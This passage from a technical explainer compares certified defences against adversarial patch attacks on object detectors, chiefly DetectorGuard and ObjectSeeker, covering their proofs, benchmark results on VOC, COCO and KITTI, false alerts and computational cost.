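| Match | box | ones | the box |
| Benign mismatch | box | no ones | the box |
| Malicious mismatch | no box | cluster of ones | alert, no boxes |

In the street scene from the first section, a confidence threshold of 0.7 left boxes only on the car and the nearby pedestrian. Suppose the map has 1s on the car but not on the nearby pedestrian. The car is then a match and the pedestrian a benign mismatch, and both keep their boxes. If the map also has a cluster of 1s on the cyclist, who has no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert even though nobody has attacked the image. If the distant pedestrian has neither a box nor a cluster, DetectorGuard misses that person without raising an alert.

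### Why hiding a certified object raises an alert

To hide an object without triggering an alert, an attacker must remove both its box and its cluster. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the base detector completely, so it depends only on the objectness map.

By the receptive-field formula, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt a block of at most 8 × 8 cells. Negative scores are set to zero, so the attacker can lower an object's scores in that block only to zero. Raising the background score has no effect because the map doesn't use it, and raising an object score can only add ones to the map.

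For each patch position, the certification program therefore sets the block of scores the patch can affect to zero, recomputes the map, and checks whether DBSCAN still finds a cluster inside the annotator's box. If a cluster survives at every position, the map of any attacked image contains at least the surviving cluster for that patch's position. Then either a predicted box overlaps the object, or no predicted box does and the whole cluster remains, which triggers the alert.

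The map does not record labels, so a box of the wrong class can also remove its ones. In practice, a box that touches only the edge of a pedestrian will often leave enough ones to trigger an alert, but the certificate guarantees only some overlap.

A patch on the object does the most damage. A cell's total depends on features up to seven cells away, and nearer features count for more because they share more windows with the cell. If an object gives all the surrounding cells the same score, zeroing an 8 × 8 block centred on one cell removes 56% of that cell's total. The cell then stays at 1 only if its clean total was at least 2.3 times the limit. A far-patch, at least eight cells from the object, can hardly change the total.

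### Where the classifier's mistakes go

On clean images, the robust classifier makes three kinds of mistake, and DetectorGuard treats each differently. The classifier confuses classes such as bicycles and motorbikes, reports objects where there is only background, and mistakes real objects for background.

Discarding the labels eliminates class confusion. The binarizing threshold and the clustering step reduce the number of invented objects, because weak or scattered responses do not form a cluster. An object missing from the binary map does no harm on a clean image if the base detector has found it, because DetectorGuard outputs the box even when the map has no ones beneath it. For the same reason, DetectorGuard cannot detect a box drawn around an object that does not exist.

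The design therefore lowers clean performance only through alerts. An alert occurs when the predictor marks background as an object densely enough to form a cluster, or when it detects a real object that the base detector missed. Xiang and Mittal could therefore choose cautious settings, under which the predictor rarely reports objects that aren't there but misses many real ones.

### The 2021 results

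Besides the two real detectors, Xiang and Mittal simulated a perfect one by using the annotators' boxes. All results in the table are percentages. False alert rates and certified recall are for a clean recall of 80% (60% on COCO). Xiang and Mittal calculated certified recall on 500 images per dataset.

| Dataset and base detector | AP undefended | AP defended | False alerts | Certified, far-patch | Certified, close-patch | Certified, over-patch |
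|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, perfect | 100 | 99.3 | 0.9 | 28.6 | 20.7 | 8.3 |
| VOC, YOLOv4 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 90.0 | 89.6 | 2.9 | 25.7 | 19.4 | 8.0 |
| COCO, perfect | 100 | 99.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| COCO, YOLOv4 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 66.7 | 66.5 | 0.9 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| KITTI, perfect | 100 | 99.0 | 1.5 | 32.0 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
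| KITTI, YOLOv4 | 93.1 | 92.4 | 1.7 | 30.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 89.9 | 89.1 | 1.4 | 31.6 | 11.0 | 2.1 |

On KITTI with YOLOv4, DetectorGuard lowered AP by 0.7 points, from 93.1% to 92.4%. It also raised false alerts on 1.7% of the test images, or about 25 of roughly 1,496 (a fifth of the dataset's 7,481). In return, about 31 of every 100 labelled objects had a guarantee against a distant patch, 11 against a nearby one and 2 against a patch on the object itself.

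Even the far-patch figures are low, and the attack is not the main cause. A far-patch barely affects the object's cells, so these figures are close to the share of objects that produce a cluster on a clean image. A small test on 50 VOC images supports this. Certified recall against far-patches was 27.3% with either one or two 32-pixel patches, and it stayed the same when the two patches shrank to 16 pixels. With the perfect base detector, then, about seven in ten VOC and KITTI objects fail to produce a solid cluster even without an attack. DetectorGuard tolerates these misses on clean images, but it cannot certify the missed objects, as Xiang and Mittal acknowledge.

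Object size explains much of this. Three quarters of KITTI objects are smaller in area than a 64 × 64 square, which leaves little room for a solid cluster. Classes with larger objects do better, and about 60% of dogs in VOC have a certificate against close-patches, compared with 18.6% to 20.7% of all VOC objects. Shrinking the patch from 32 pixels to 8 helped much less, raising certified recall by 2.0 points for close-patches and 2.8 for over-patches.

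### Why average precision hardly registers the alerts

With the perfect base detector, precision is always 100% and objects in images with false alerts count as missed, so AP equals the share of objects in images without false alerts. On VOC, the 0.9% of images with false alerts contain 0.7% of the objects, so AP is 99.3%.

With a real detector, the link between alerts and AP is much weaker. YOLOv4 on VOC had false alerts on 4.0% of images, yet AP fell by only 0.5 points. The 4.0% was measured at the confidence threshold that gives 80% recall, whereas AP covers all thresholds. At lower thresholds, the base detector outputs more boxes, which cover more of the objectness map. This removes many of the alerts and restores the boxes they withheld. AP therefore partly reflects settings that raise few alerts but output too many false boxes for a car to use.

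A car uses one setting at a time. If YOLOv4 ran at 80% recall on images like those in VOC, one image in 25 would have no boxes, which the half-point drop in AP doesn't show.

### What a false alert points to

The perfect base detector has a box on every labelled object, so any leftover cluster must lie on background or on something the annotators did not label. Such clusters caused false alerts in 0.9% of VOC images. With YOLOv4 and the same objectness map, 4.0% of images had false alerts. In at least 3.1% of images, then, the alert would disappear if every labelled object had a complete box. These make up more than three quarters of YOLOv4's false alerts on VOC, and they come from real objects that YOLOv4 missed or only partly covered.

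These alerts are false only in the sense that there was no attack. The detector did miss something, and that information is useful to a car. But DetectorGuard makes poor use of it, because it outputs only the alert, without the cluster's position or the good boxes on everything else.

The same reasoning explains few of the alerts on KITTI, where the rate was 1.7% with YOLOv4 and 1.5% with the perfect detector, a difference of about three images. Faster R-CNN had fewer false alerts than the perfect detector on both KITTI and COCO. Some of its extra boxes probably covered background clusters, or real objects that the annotators had left out. The objects that detectors miss on KITTI may also be mostly small and distant, and so unlikely to produce a cluster. Most false alerts on road images may therefore be the predictor's own mistakes, which would make them less useful as warnings than the VOC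 result suggests.

### Tuning

Xiang and Mittal varied the main settings on VOC with the perfect base detector. Lowering the binarizing threshold puts more ones on the map, which raises both certified recall and false alerts. They chose a threshold of 32 to keep the false alert rate below 1%. This choice didn't account for false alerts caused by missed objects, because the perfect detector misses none. With YOLOv4, the same setting gave a false alert rate of 4.0%.

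Larger windows reduce false alerts by giving the classifier more context, but they also lower certified recall because a patch affects more of them. Requiring more ones to form a cluster has the same two effects. Xiang and Mittal report both effects for a larger DBSCAN search radius too, which is odd because a wider radius takes in more cells and should make clusters easier to form.

DetectorGuard also tests a different way of combining the scores, using PatchGuard's masking instead of clipping negative scores to zero. With the perfect detector on KITTI, masking lowered false alerts from 1.5% to 1.1%, a difference of about six images, but cut certified recall against far-patches from about 32% to 17.4%. On VOC, masking raised false alerts from 0.9% to 1.1% and lowered far-patch certified recall from 28.6% to 26.2%.

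### The 2022 re-evaluation

Xiang and colleagues reran DetectorGuard's published code for the ObjectSeeker paper, with two newer base detectors (YOLOR and Swin) and the larger 1% patch.

| Dataset and base detector | AP undefended | AP defended | False alerts | Certified, far-patch | Certified, close-patch | Certified, over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 | 93.0 | 5.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
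| VOC, Swin | 93.9 | 92.8 | 3.6 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 10.4 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.6 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6 | 69.2 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2 | 93.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| KITTI, Swin | 89.5 | 89.4 | 0.1 | 23.9 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

False alerts rose on VOC and COCO and fell to almost zero on KITTI. The larger patch cannot have caused these changes, because clean images contain no patch and DetectorGuard does not use the patch size when it runs.

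The newer base detectors may account for part of the change. At a fixed recall of 80%, any detector, however good, leaves one labelled object in five without a correct box. The effect on false alerts depends on whether the objectness predictor responds to those objects, which can vary from one detector to another.

A change in the objectness predictor would explain more. On VOC and COCO, certified recall and false alerts both rose, even though the larger patch should have lowered certified recall. On KITTI, both fell. This would happen if the predictor had become more sensitive on VOC and COCO and less sensitive on KITTI, which retraining or different image sizes could have caused. The evidence is only suggestive, since the two papers also define the patch locations differently.

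The KITTI rates of 0.2% and 0.1% amount to about three images and one or two images, respectively. These counts are too small to give precise rates, since three alerts in 1,496 images are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.6%. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from about 25 alerts to three. The lower rate also came with less protection, as certified recall against over-patches fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. Combining the 0.2% false alert rate from 2022 with the 30.6% certified recall from 2021 would therefore be misleading.

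### Is the robustness free?

In their abstract, Xiang and Mittal claim provable robustness "for 'free'", meaning a loss of less than 1% in clean performance. They argue that a classifier makes only one kind of error, a wrong label, whereas a detector can miss objects or report objects that aren't there. A detector can easily avoid one of these errors by accepting more of the other, and the objectness predictor's cautious settings make this trade.

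The claim is nearly right when measured by AP. The 2021 losses were at most one point, and the later ones reached 1.3 points with YOLOR and 1.1 with Swin, both on VOC. Other robust detectors lost far more. Xiang and Mittal cite a drop of about 26 points on VOC for adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked images. However, that method defends against small changes across the whole image, not against patches.

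False alerts are the larger drawback, and an outside test found many more of them than originally reported. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that DetectorGuard wrongly flagged 15.5% of 6,071 clean images. The paper promotes a rival defence, and its base detectors included the older YOLOv2, so this is not a direct check on the original figures. The 15.5% total also conflicts with the paper's breakdown, which gives rates of 17.5% and 37.3% for the two parts of the test set. Still, all these figures are several times the original ones, which suggests the low rates may not carry over to other detectors and settings.

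DetectorGuard also needs more computation. On VOC, YOLOv4 took 54.0 milliseconds per image and the objectness predictor took 48.5, so running both on one graphics processor nearly doubles the time. With a second processor, they can run in parallel and take 54.2 milliseconds in total. Feng and colleagues measured much longer times, from about 180 milliseconds per image with YOLOv4 and YOLOv8 to 1,270 milliseconds with YOLOR.

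In the ObjectSeeker paper, Xiang and colleagues themselves criticised DetectorGuard's "heavy trade-off between robustness and clean performance" and its "troublesome false alerts". They had a reason to stress these faults, since they were presenting a better-performing successor, but the design supports their description. If the binarizing threshold were so high that no cell ever became 1, DetectorGuard would never raise an alert. Its AP would equal the base detector's, but it would certify nothing. If it raised an alert on every image, no attacker could hide an object without triggering one, but the car would never receive a box. The loss of less than 1% comes from a setting close to the first extreme, and at that setting about 98% of objects in KITTI have no guarantee against a patch placed on them.

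## How does ObjectSeeker exchange extra boxes and computation for a guarantee?

DetectorGuard can certify only the objects that its attack-resistant classifier recognises, a minority of those in KITTI. ObjectSeeker runs the ordinary detector on many masked copies of the image rather than relying on such a classifier. It then combines the boxes from all the runs, and this step causes most of the loss of clean accuracy.

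### Half-image masks

ObjectSeeker lays k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image. Each vertical line produces two masked copies, one with everything to its left blacked out and one with everything to its right. Each horizontal line does the same for the areas above and below it. This gives 4k masked copies, or 120 at the default k = 30. The detector runs on each of them and once on the original. Xiang and colleagues call the boxes from the masked copies "masked boxes" and those from the original "base boxes".

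Unlike PatchCleanser, the masking defence for classifiers, ObjectSeeker does not need masks matched to the size of the patch, because a mask covering half the image hides a small sticker as well as a large poster. Zheng and colleagues write that certified defences are limited by a predefined patch size and number. ObjectSeeker is limited by the number, but only its certification program needs the size as an input. The defence itself runs with the same settings whatever the patch looks like.

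The patch's location determines how much of an object remains visible after masking. If the patch is to the right of a pedestrian and a vertical line runs between them, blacking out everything to the right of that line removes the patch and leaves the whole pedestrian. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide, the default lines are about 41 pixels apart. A far-patch is more than 128 pixels from the object, so about three lines fit in the gap.

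A close-patch may touch the pedestrian. The nearest usable line can then be up to 41 pixels past the patch's edge, on the pedestrian's side, so a mask that covers the patch could also cover the whole of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide.

Patches on the object are the hardest to defend against. If a 96-pixel square patch (1% of a 1280 × 720 frame) covers the middle of a car 200 pixels wide and 100 tall, only 52 pixels of the car's width remain on either side. The nearest line that masks the whole patch leaves between 11 and 52 of those pixels visible, and the detector has to recognise the car from that strip. The same patch would cover a 40 × 100 pedestrian almost completely.

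### Removing the duplicates

The 121 runs may find the same car dozens of times, and many of the boxes enclose only the visible part. ObjectSeeker first deletes any masked box whose IoA with a single base box of the same label exceeds a threshold τ, which is 0.6 by default. IoA is the fraction of the masked box's area that lies inside the base box. IoU would miss many duplicates, because a box around the front of a car has a low IoU with a box around the whole car, even though the smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one.

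ObjectSeeker then groups the remaining masked boxes with DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that DetectorGuard also uses. Two boxes are neighbours if about 90% of one lies inside the other. ObjectSeeker replaces each group with one box that covers all its members. A group may have a single member, so isolated boxes are never discarded. The final output consists of all the base boxes and these merged boxes.

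On a clean image, ObjectSeeker normally uses the base box on the car to remove all the car's masked boxes, so the output is the same as without the defence. If a patch hides the car from the base run, there is no base box, so ObjectSeeker keeps the masked boxes and merges them into the detection.

### Deriving the certificate

The proof assumes that the attacker controls all the base boxes and all the masked boxes from copies in which any of the patch is visible. The only boxes the attacker cannot control come from copies in which a mask covers the whole patch. The attacker can still try to plant a base box that deletes these boxes without covering the object.

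Write b_m for a masked box, b_gt for the annotator's box around the object, and |b| for the area of a box. To delete b_m, a base box must cover more than τ|b_m| of its pixels. Some of those pixels may lie outside the object, but no more than |b_m outside b_gt|, the area of the masked box that extends beyond the object. All the others lie on the object. The deleting box must therefore cover more than this fraction of the object:

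(|b_m| · τ − |b_m outside b_gt|) / |b_gt|

If the fraction exceeds the required coverage T, deleting the masked box cannot help the attacker, because the base box that causes the deletion is itself a good enough detection.

The 200 × 100 car covers 20,000 pixels. Suppose the detector sees only part of the car and draws a masked box of 13,000 pixels, 1,000 of them outside the car. A base box must cover more than 7,800 of these 13,000 pixels to delete the masked box. At least 6,800 of the covered pixels lie on the car, so the bound is 6,800 / 20,000 = 0.34, and the masked box passes for any T below 0.34.

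If 9,000 of the masked box's 13,000 pixels lie outside the car, perhaps because the detector put the car and a hedge in one box, the bound is (7,800 − 9,000) / 20,000 = −0.06, and the masked box fails even at T = 0. The attacker could create a base box covering only the hedge, which would overlap 69% of the masked box and delete it.

At T = 0 and τ = 0.6, the condition amounts to a simple rule: more than 40% of the masked box must lie on the object. The certification program applies it as follows:

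- For each allowed patch position, it selects the masks that cover the whole patch.
- It runs the detector on the clean image under each of those masks, which gives the same boxes as an attacked image would.
- It looks for one box that meets the condition. If every patch position has such a box, the object is certified.

Merging cannot break the guarantee, because a merged box covers at least as much of the object as any of the boxes that went into it. But merging can make the detection much less useful. An attacker could make the detector draw an image-sized "car" box in a copy where the patch is visible. ObjectSeeker would merge the accurate box into it, and the result would satisfy the certificate without showing where the car is.

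### Extra boxes first, missed objects later

ObjectSeeker never removes a box that the undefended detector produces. At a fixed confidence threshold, it therefore finds every object in a clean image that the undefended detector finds, and its masked runs may find others. Any loss of clean accuracy at that threshold comes from extra boxes.

Some of these extra boxes come from changed labels. Xiang and colleagues found that detectors confuse similar classes, such as motorbikes and bicycles or cars and buses, when a mask hides part of the object. A mask that hides a cyclist's bicycle leaves what looks very like a pedestrian. A base box labelled "cyclist" cannot remove a box labelled "pedestrian", so the output contains both. Other extra boxes may lie on real objects that the base run missed, but fit too loosely to count as correct. AP counts all of these as false positives, the same as a pedestrian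 box on a litter bin, although a car would react to them quite differently.

Restoring the original precision means raising a confidence threshold, which can cause more objects to be missed. Suppose an undefended detector outputs 90 boxes for 100 objects and 81 are correct, giving 90% precision and 81% recall. ObjectSeeker adds two wrong boxes, which lowers precision to 88% but doesn't change recall. Raising the threshold might then discard two of the detector's own wrong boxes and one correct one. Precision returns to about 90%, but recall falls to 80% because one more object goes undetected.

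The alternative is to raise the threshold for masked boxes only. That removes extra boxes without losing any base boxes, but it also leaves fewer masked boxes to certify objects with. In the experiments the two thresholds move together:

γ_m = max(α, γ_b + (1 − γ_b) · β)

Here γ_b is the confidence threshold for base boxes, γ_m is the threshold for masked boxes, and α and β are constants chosen for each detector and dataset. For YOLOR on VOC, both constants are 0.8, so a base threshold of 0.5 gives a masked threshold of 0.9. Masked boxes must always meet a higher threshold than base boxes, which filters out many poor ones.

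In AP, this exchange appears as slightly lower precision at the same recall. For YOLOR on VOC, ObjectSeeker's precision-recall curve nearly coincides with the undefended detector's, but it is slightly lower where precision is above 85%. A car would probably need to operate in that range. If ObjectSeeker didn't remove duplicate boxes, its precision would be very low across the whole curve.

ObjectSeeker is no safer than the undefended detector against patches that create false objects, and it may be less safe. It always keeps the base detector's boxes, so if a patch makes that detector report an object that does not exist, ObjectSeeker reports it too. A false box in any masked copy may also reach the output, which gives the attacker up to 120 more chances.

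### Clean accuracy and certified recall

The table gives results in percent for the standard version, which also certifies the label. Certified recall is for a single 1% patch, at T = 0 and the usual clean recall for each dataset.

| Dataset and base detector | AP undefended | AP defended | Certified, far-patch | Certified, close-patch | Certified, over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
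| VOC, Swin | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI, Swin | 89.5 | 89.4 | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |

ObjectSeeker loses 1.3 to 1.4 points of AP on VOC, 0.7 to 1.0 on COCO and 0.1 to 0.3 on KITTI. On KITTI with YOLOR, its AP is within 0.1 points of DetectorGuard's. It certifies more than three times as many objects against distant patches and about fifteen times as many against patches on the object, and it never withholds its boxes. It still gives no guarantee for nine in ten KITTI objects when the patch is on the object.

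The loss of about one point is partly a choice. Xiang and colleagues picked k = 30 and τ = 0.6 because these settings kept the loss near that level on a validation set. A designer willing to lose more AP could certify more objects. Xiang and colleagues also split the test images into two random halves and found almost the same curves for each, so the settings do not depend on one particular set of images.

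The KITTI tests used the VOC settings unchanged, so the settings don't explain the smaller loss on KITTI. One reason is probably that KITTI's three broad classes leave little room for confused labels, since cars and buses count as the same thing. Results from a variant of ObjectSeeker that ignores labels when it removes duplicates support this. The variant raised AP by 0.3 points on VOC with both detectors, but on KITTI by only 0.1 with YOLOR and not at all with Swin. Object size may also matter. Many lines cross a dog that fills half a VOC photograph, and each one yields two partial views of it, whereas only one or two vertical lines cross a distant pedestrian.

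The label-free variant's certified recall on VOC is also about three to four points higher, because a box with the wrong label now counts as finding the object. The version that certifies labels loses more clean accuracy, but its guarantee includes the label.

Certified recall against distant and nearby patches barely changed when the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, because a mask can still separate a larger patch from an object it doesn't touch. Certified recall against over-patches fell steadily, as larger patches hid more of each object. It was already low at 1%, partly because 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than a patch of that size. Patch shape made only a modest difference. For rectangles of equal area with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, over-patch certified recall on VOC ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%.

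### What each setting does

Xiang and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, mainly with YOLOR on VOC.

More lines raise certified recall because a line is more likely to run close to the edge of the patch, so the mask hides less of the object. Recall rose almost no further beyond k = 30. More lines also produce more masked boxes, some of which are not deleted, so AP falls, though by less than half a point over the range tested. For the car with a patch on its middle, even infinitely close lines would leave only 52 pixels visible on either side.

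That result may not carry over to road images. A gap of 3% of the image between lines is small compared with most objects on VOC, but on KITTI it is about the width of a nearby pedestrian. Certified recall on KITTI drops from 82.3% for far-patches to 48.9% for close-patches, as one would expect if masks often hid the object along with the patch. Finer lines might recover some of these objects but would require even more runs.

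Lowering the confidence threshold for masked boxes raises certified recall, because more boxes are available to prove that an object can be found, but it lowers precision because more of those boxes are wrong. This setting probably explains some of the differences between detectors in the table. On COCO, Swin used α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, against 0.7 and 0.5 for YOLOR, and certified fewer objects despite nearly equal AP. However, the two detectors' confidence scores are not directly comparable, so Swin's filter may not have been stricter in practice.

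The floor α also limits how much a more permissive base threshold can raise certified recall. Certified recall generally rises with clean recall, and the gap between them stays roughly constant. On COCO with YOLOR, however, certified recall stops rising once clean recall passes 70%, because the masked threshold has reached its floor and no more masked boxes are added.

Lowering τ makes duplicates easier to delete, which improves AP but weakens the certificate. At τ = 0.3, a base box can delete the 13,000-pixel masked box by covering only 3,900 of its pixels. In the passing example, the bound then drops from 0.34 to (3,900 − 1,000) / 20,000, or about 0.15. The box still passes at T = 0 but would fail at T = 0.2. In the experiments, lowering τ likewise reduced certified recall mildly at T = 0 and drastically at T = 0.2. The settings for merging boxes changed clean performance by only about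 0.2 points and cannot affect the guarantee.

### The price in computation

By default, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, while an undefended detector runs once. DetectorGuard only doubles the running time. If the running time must stay below about 20 times that of an undefended detector, which allows ObjectSeeker four lines in each direction, DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker.

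Xiang and colleagues timed a lighter setting, k = 10, on NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics cards. At an image size of 1,280 pixels, one card took 770.6 milliseconds per image and eight cards took 117.4. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced the eight-card time to about 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second. At the same speed per run, the default 121 runs would take about 2.3 seconds on one card at full size. A car at 50 km/h travels about 32 metres in that time.

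The 40-millisecond setting kept certified recall at 58.4%, compared with 58.8% at the larger image size. These figures presumably describe far-patches, since they almost match the default far-patch result of 58.9%. Using fewer lines should also do the least harm for far-patches. With ten lines in each direction, neighbouring lines are an eleventh of the image apart, and a far-patch is more than a tenth of the image from the object, so a line always falls between them. For a patch touching the object, the nearest line could be more than 100 pixels away in a 1,280-pixel frame, and the mask could cover a whole pedestrian or small car.

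Using smaller images also loses less detail on VOC than it would for driving. VOC photographs are typically about 500 pixels wide, so they lose no detail at 640 pixels, but they do at 320, where certified recall fell to 41.2%. KITTI images are about 1,240 pixels wide, and halving them would shrink a 20-pixel pedestrian to 10 pixels. The 40-millisecond figure therefore shows that the method can run at video speed on eight cards, but not that it can achieve the KITTI results in the table at that speed.

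For real-time systems, Xiang and colleagues also suggest applying the defence to only some frames. The guarantee would hold only for those frames, and the car would have to carry each detection over to the next protected frame.

### Two patches

The standard masks fail if two patches lie on opposite sides of an object, because a mask that hides both hides the object too. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried every combination of two masks. For example, if a pedestrian stands between two patches, one mask can black out everything to the pedestrian's left and the other everything to the right, which hides both patches and leaves the pedestrian visible in a vertical strip.

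To defend against two patches, ObjectSeeker combined the 40 masks for k = 10 in pairs, which gives 820 different combinations if each mask also pairs with itself. The test used 200 VOC images and two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. ObjectSeeker had the same AP as the undefended YOLOR, 94.4%. Certified recall was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches.

Two patches can be placed in more than 100 billion ways in a typical image, and the program checked only one in 2,500 of them. A certificate requires every placement to pass, so the true figures could be lower. The error may be small, since shifting a patch without crossing a line leaves the same masks available. Time is the larger obstacle, because 820 runs at about 19 milliseconds each, the single-card speed above, would take about 15 seconds per image.

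### Certified detectors since 2023

Xiang and colleagues presented ObjectSeeker at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. Five searches of arXiv and four of the wider web, up to December 2026, found no later certified patch defence for object detectors. The searches did not separately cover transformer-based detectors, tracking in video or the formal verification of box outputs, so a later defence may well exist.

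In early 2023, a survey by Xiang and colleagues listed DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker as the only two certified defences for detectors. A 2025 survey, *From Vulnerability to Robustness*, concentrates on defences from 2023 to 2025 and discusses ObjectSeeker alongside newer methods that locate and remove patches, including PAD, NAPGuard and Saliuitl. It describes only ObjectSeeker in that group as having a formal guarantee.

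The newer detector Ad_YOLO+ has no certified guarantee. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) report a "provable" accuracy of 74.63% for it in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, but the paper contains no proof, and the figure comes from tests against patches that the team generated. Ad_YOLO+ is a YOLOv5 detector trained on both clean and attacked images, with "adversarial patch" as an extra class. It needs only one run per image, processes 18 images per second and reaches 85.4% accuracy on clean COCO images. Its accuracy fell for patches generated from other datasets, and it failed to detect some of those patches at all.

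The most closely related certified defence is *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and colleagues, 2025), which protects classifiers that list the objects in an image. It treats the list as separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a person, and protects each answer with an existing certified defence such as PatchCleanser. In tests on COCO and VOC, it achieved some certified robustness with high clean performance. The guarantee covers labels but not boxes, so it could confirm that a street scene contains a person, but not whether that person is on the pavement or in front of the car.

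## What does the cost buy, compared with defences that offer no proof?

On KITTI, ObjectSeeker loses a few tenths of a point of clean AP and runs the detector 121 times per image. With YOLOR, it certifies that about four in five objects cannot be hidden by a single distant patch, and that about one in ten cannot be hidden by a patch on the object. Defences without a proof often keep a higher AP when researchers attack them, and some are much faster. The comparison depends on exactly what the certificate guarantees and on how well the unproven defences withstand attackers who know about them.

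### How much of an object the guarantee covers

The headline figures use T = 0, so a certified pedestrian may get a box that covers only a very small part of them. How often the guarantee is this weak depends on where the patch is. For each certified object, ObjectSeeker's formula gives the minimum fraction of the object that at least one box is guaranteed to cover. This fraction cannot exceed the deletion threshold τ, which is 0.6 by default, and it reaches that limit only if the detector draws a perfect box on a masked copy.

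Xiang and colleagues report certified recall on VOC at T = 0 and averaged over all values of T. An object with a guaranteed coverage of 0.3 counts as certified for the lowest 30% of T values, so dividing the average recall by the recall at T = 0 gives the mean guaranteed coverage of the certified objects.

| Patch location (VOC, YOLOR) | Certified at T = 0 | Average over all T | Mean guaranteed coverage |
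|---|---|---|---|
| Far-patch | 58.9% | 34.5% | 59% |
| Close-patch | 46.7% | 25.7% | 55% |
| Over-patch | 18.0% | 4.35% | 24% |

Choosing T = 0 makes the results look much better than they should for patches on the object, but only very slightly better for patches that do not touch it, because there the guarantee is almost as strong as τ allows. Raising τ would allow a stronger guarantee, but it would also leave more duplicate boxes on clean images, which would lower clean accuracy.

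A box around the entire image still passes at every value of T. A designer can't exploit this by always drawing huge boxes, because clean AP uses IoU and would fall sharply. But the detector may output such a box on an attacked image.

Xiang and colleagues therefore built a variant that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, the same standard as in the clean test. It handles masked boxes separately if they lie more than 5% of the image away from the mask. These boxes should enclose the whole object and nearly coincide, so the defence can recognise duplicates by their IoU. It deletes one of these boxes as a duplicate of a base box only if the IoU between the two exceeds 0.8.

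Let B be the area that the masked box shares with the object, A the part of the object it misses, and C the part of the masked box outside the object. Any base box that deletes the masked box must then have an IoU with the object of more than

(0.8 · B − 0.2 · C) / (A + B + C)

Suppose the masked box for a 200 × 100 pixel car has the right size but sits 30 pixels too far to the right. Then B is 17,000 pixels, A and C are 3,000 each, and the bound is 13,000 / 23,000, or 0.57, so the car is certified. At 40 pixels off, the bound is exactly 0.5 and the certificate fails, although the box's IoU of 0.67 would pass the clean test.

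| Dataset and base detector | Clean AP, standard version | Clean AP, IoU version | Far-patch certified, any overlap | Far-patch certified, IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 92.9 | 92.8 | 58.9 | 48.3 |
| VOC, Swin | 92.6 | 92.0 | 68.0 | 34.9 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 69.3 | 69.2 | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| COCO, Swin | 68.9 | 68.6 | 34.9 | 28.6 |

The stricter guarantee lowers clean AP by at most a further 0.6 points, but it covers fewer objects, only about half as many with Swin on VOC. It also holds only for far-patches. When a 96-pixel patch covers the middle of that car, a tight box around the strip still visible on one side has an IoU of at most 0.26 with the car.

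### Which objects have no guarantee

Certified recall rises with object size, and rises most for patches placed on the object, because the 1% patch is larger than many objects, including nearly half of those in COCO.

For distant objects, however, this threat model allows the attacker a very large patch. If a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall appears 100 pixels tall in a 1280 × 720 frame, a 96-pixel patch beside them would be about 1.7 metres wide. A 40-centimetre print on their T-shirt would be only 23 pixels wide and cover about 0.06% of the frame. The low over-patch figures therefore partly reflect patches much larger than a print on clothing.

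ObjectSeeker might not certify that pedestrian against the T-shirt either. Its horizontal mask lines are about 23 pixels apart in such a frame, so a mask that hides the print may leave only the legs visible.

The guarantee also doesn't cover patches that create false objects or, in the standard version, scenes with more than one patch, such as one with two pedestrians in patterned T-shirts.

### A lower limit that the car cannot see

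Certified recall is a lower limit on protection because the certification program counts every doubtful case in the attacker's favour. The limit is guaranteed only for the test images and is an estimate for new streets.

It also doesn't show which objects are safe. With ObjectSeeker, about 82% of objects like those in KITTI are safe from a distant patch, but without the annotators' boxes, a car can't determine whether the pedestrian ahead is one of them.

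For classifiers, MRCert can issue certificates on live images, even ones that already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues achieve this by proving that the answer would stay the same if any one patch-sized region changed. One such change would turn a patched image back into the clean original, so the answer must be the one that MRCert would have given without the attack. The method has two routes:

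- If the label is the same under every pair of masks, MRCert treats the image as unattacked and returns that label. It adds a certificate if the label also survives every combination of three masks.
- Otherwise, it looks for one mask under which the label stays the same whichever two masks it adds, since that mask has probably covered a patch. It returns the label found there, and adds a certificate if the label under some mask survives any three more.

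If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, it will keep both its label and its certificate under any single-patch attack. Few images pass this test when the masks are large. The table compares MRCert on ImageNet with PatchCURE, the faster masking defence from 2024. The attacked images come from a real attack on 500 photographs.

| ImageNet results, in percent | MRCert, 16-pixel patch | PatchCURE, 16-pixel patch | MRCert, 32-pixel patch | PatchCURE, 32-pixel patch |
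|---|---|---|---|---|
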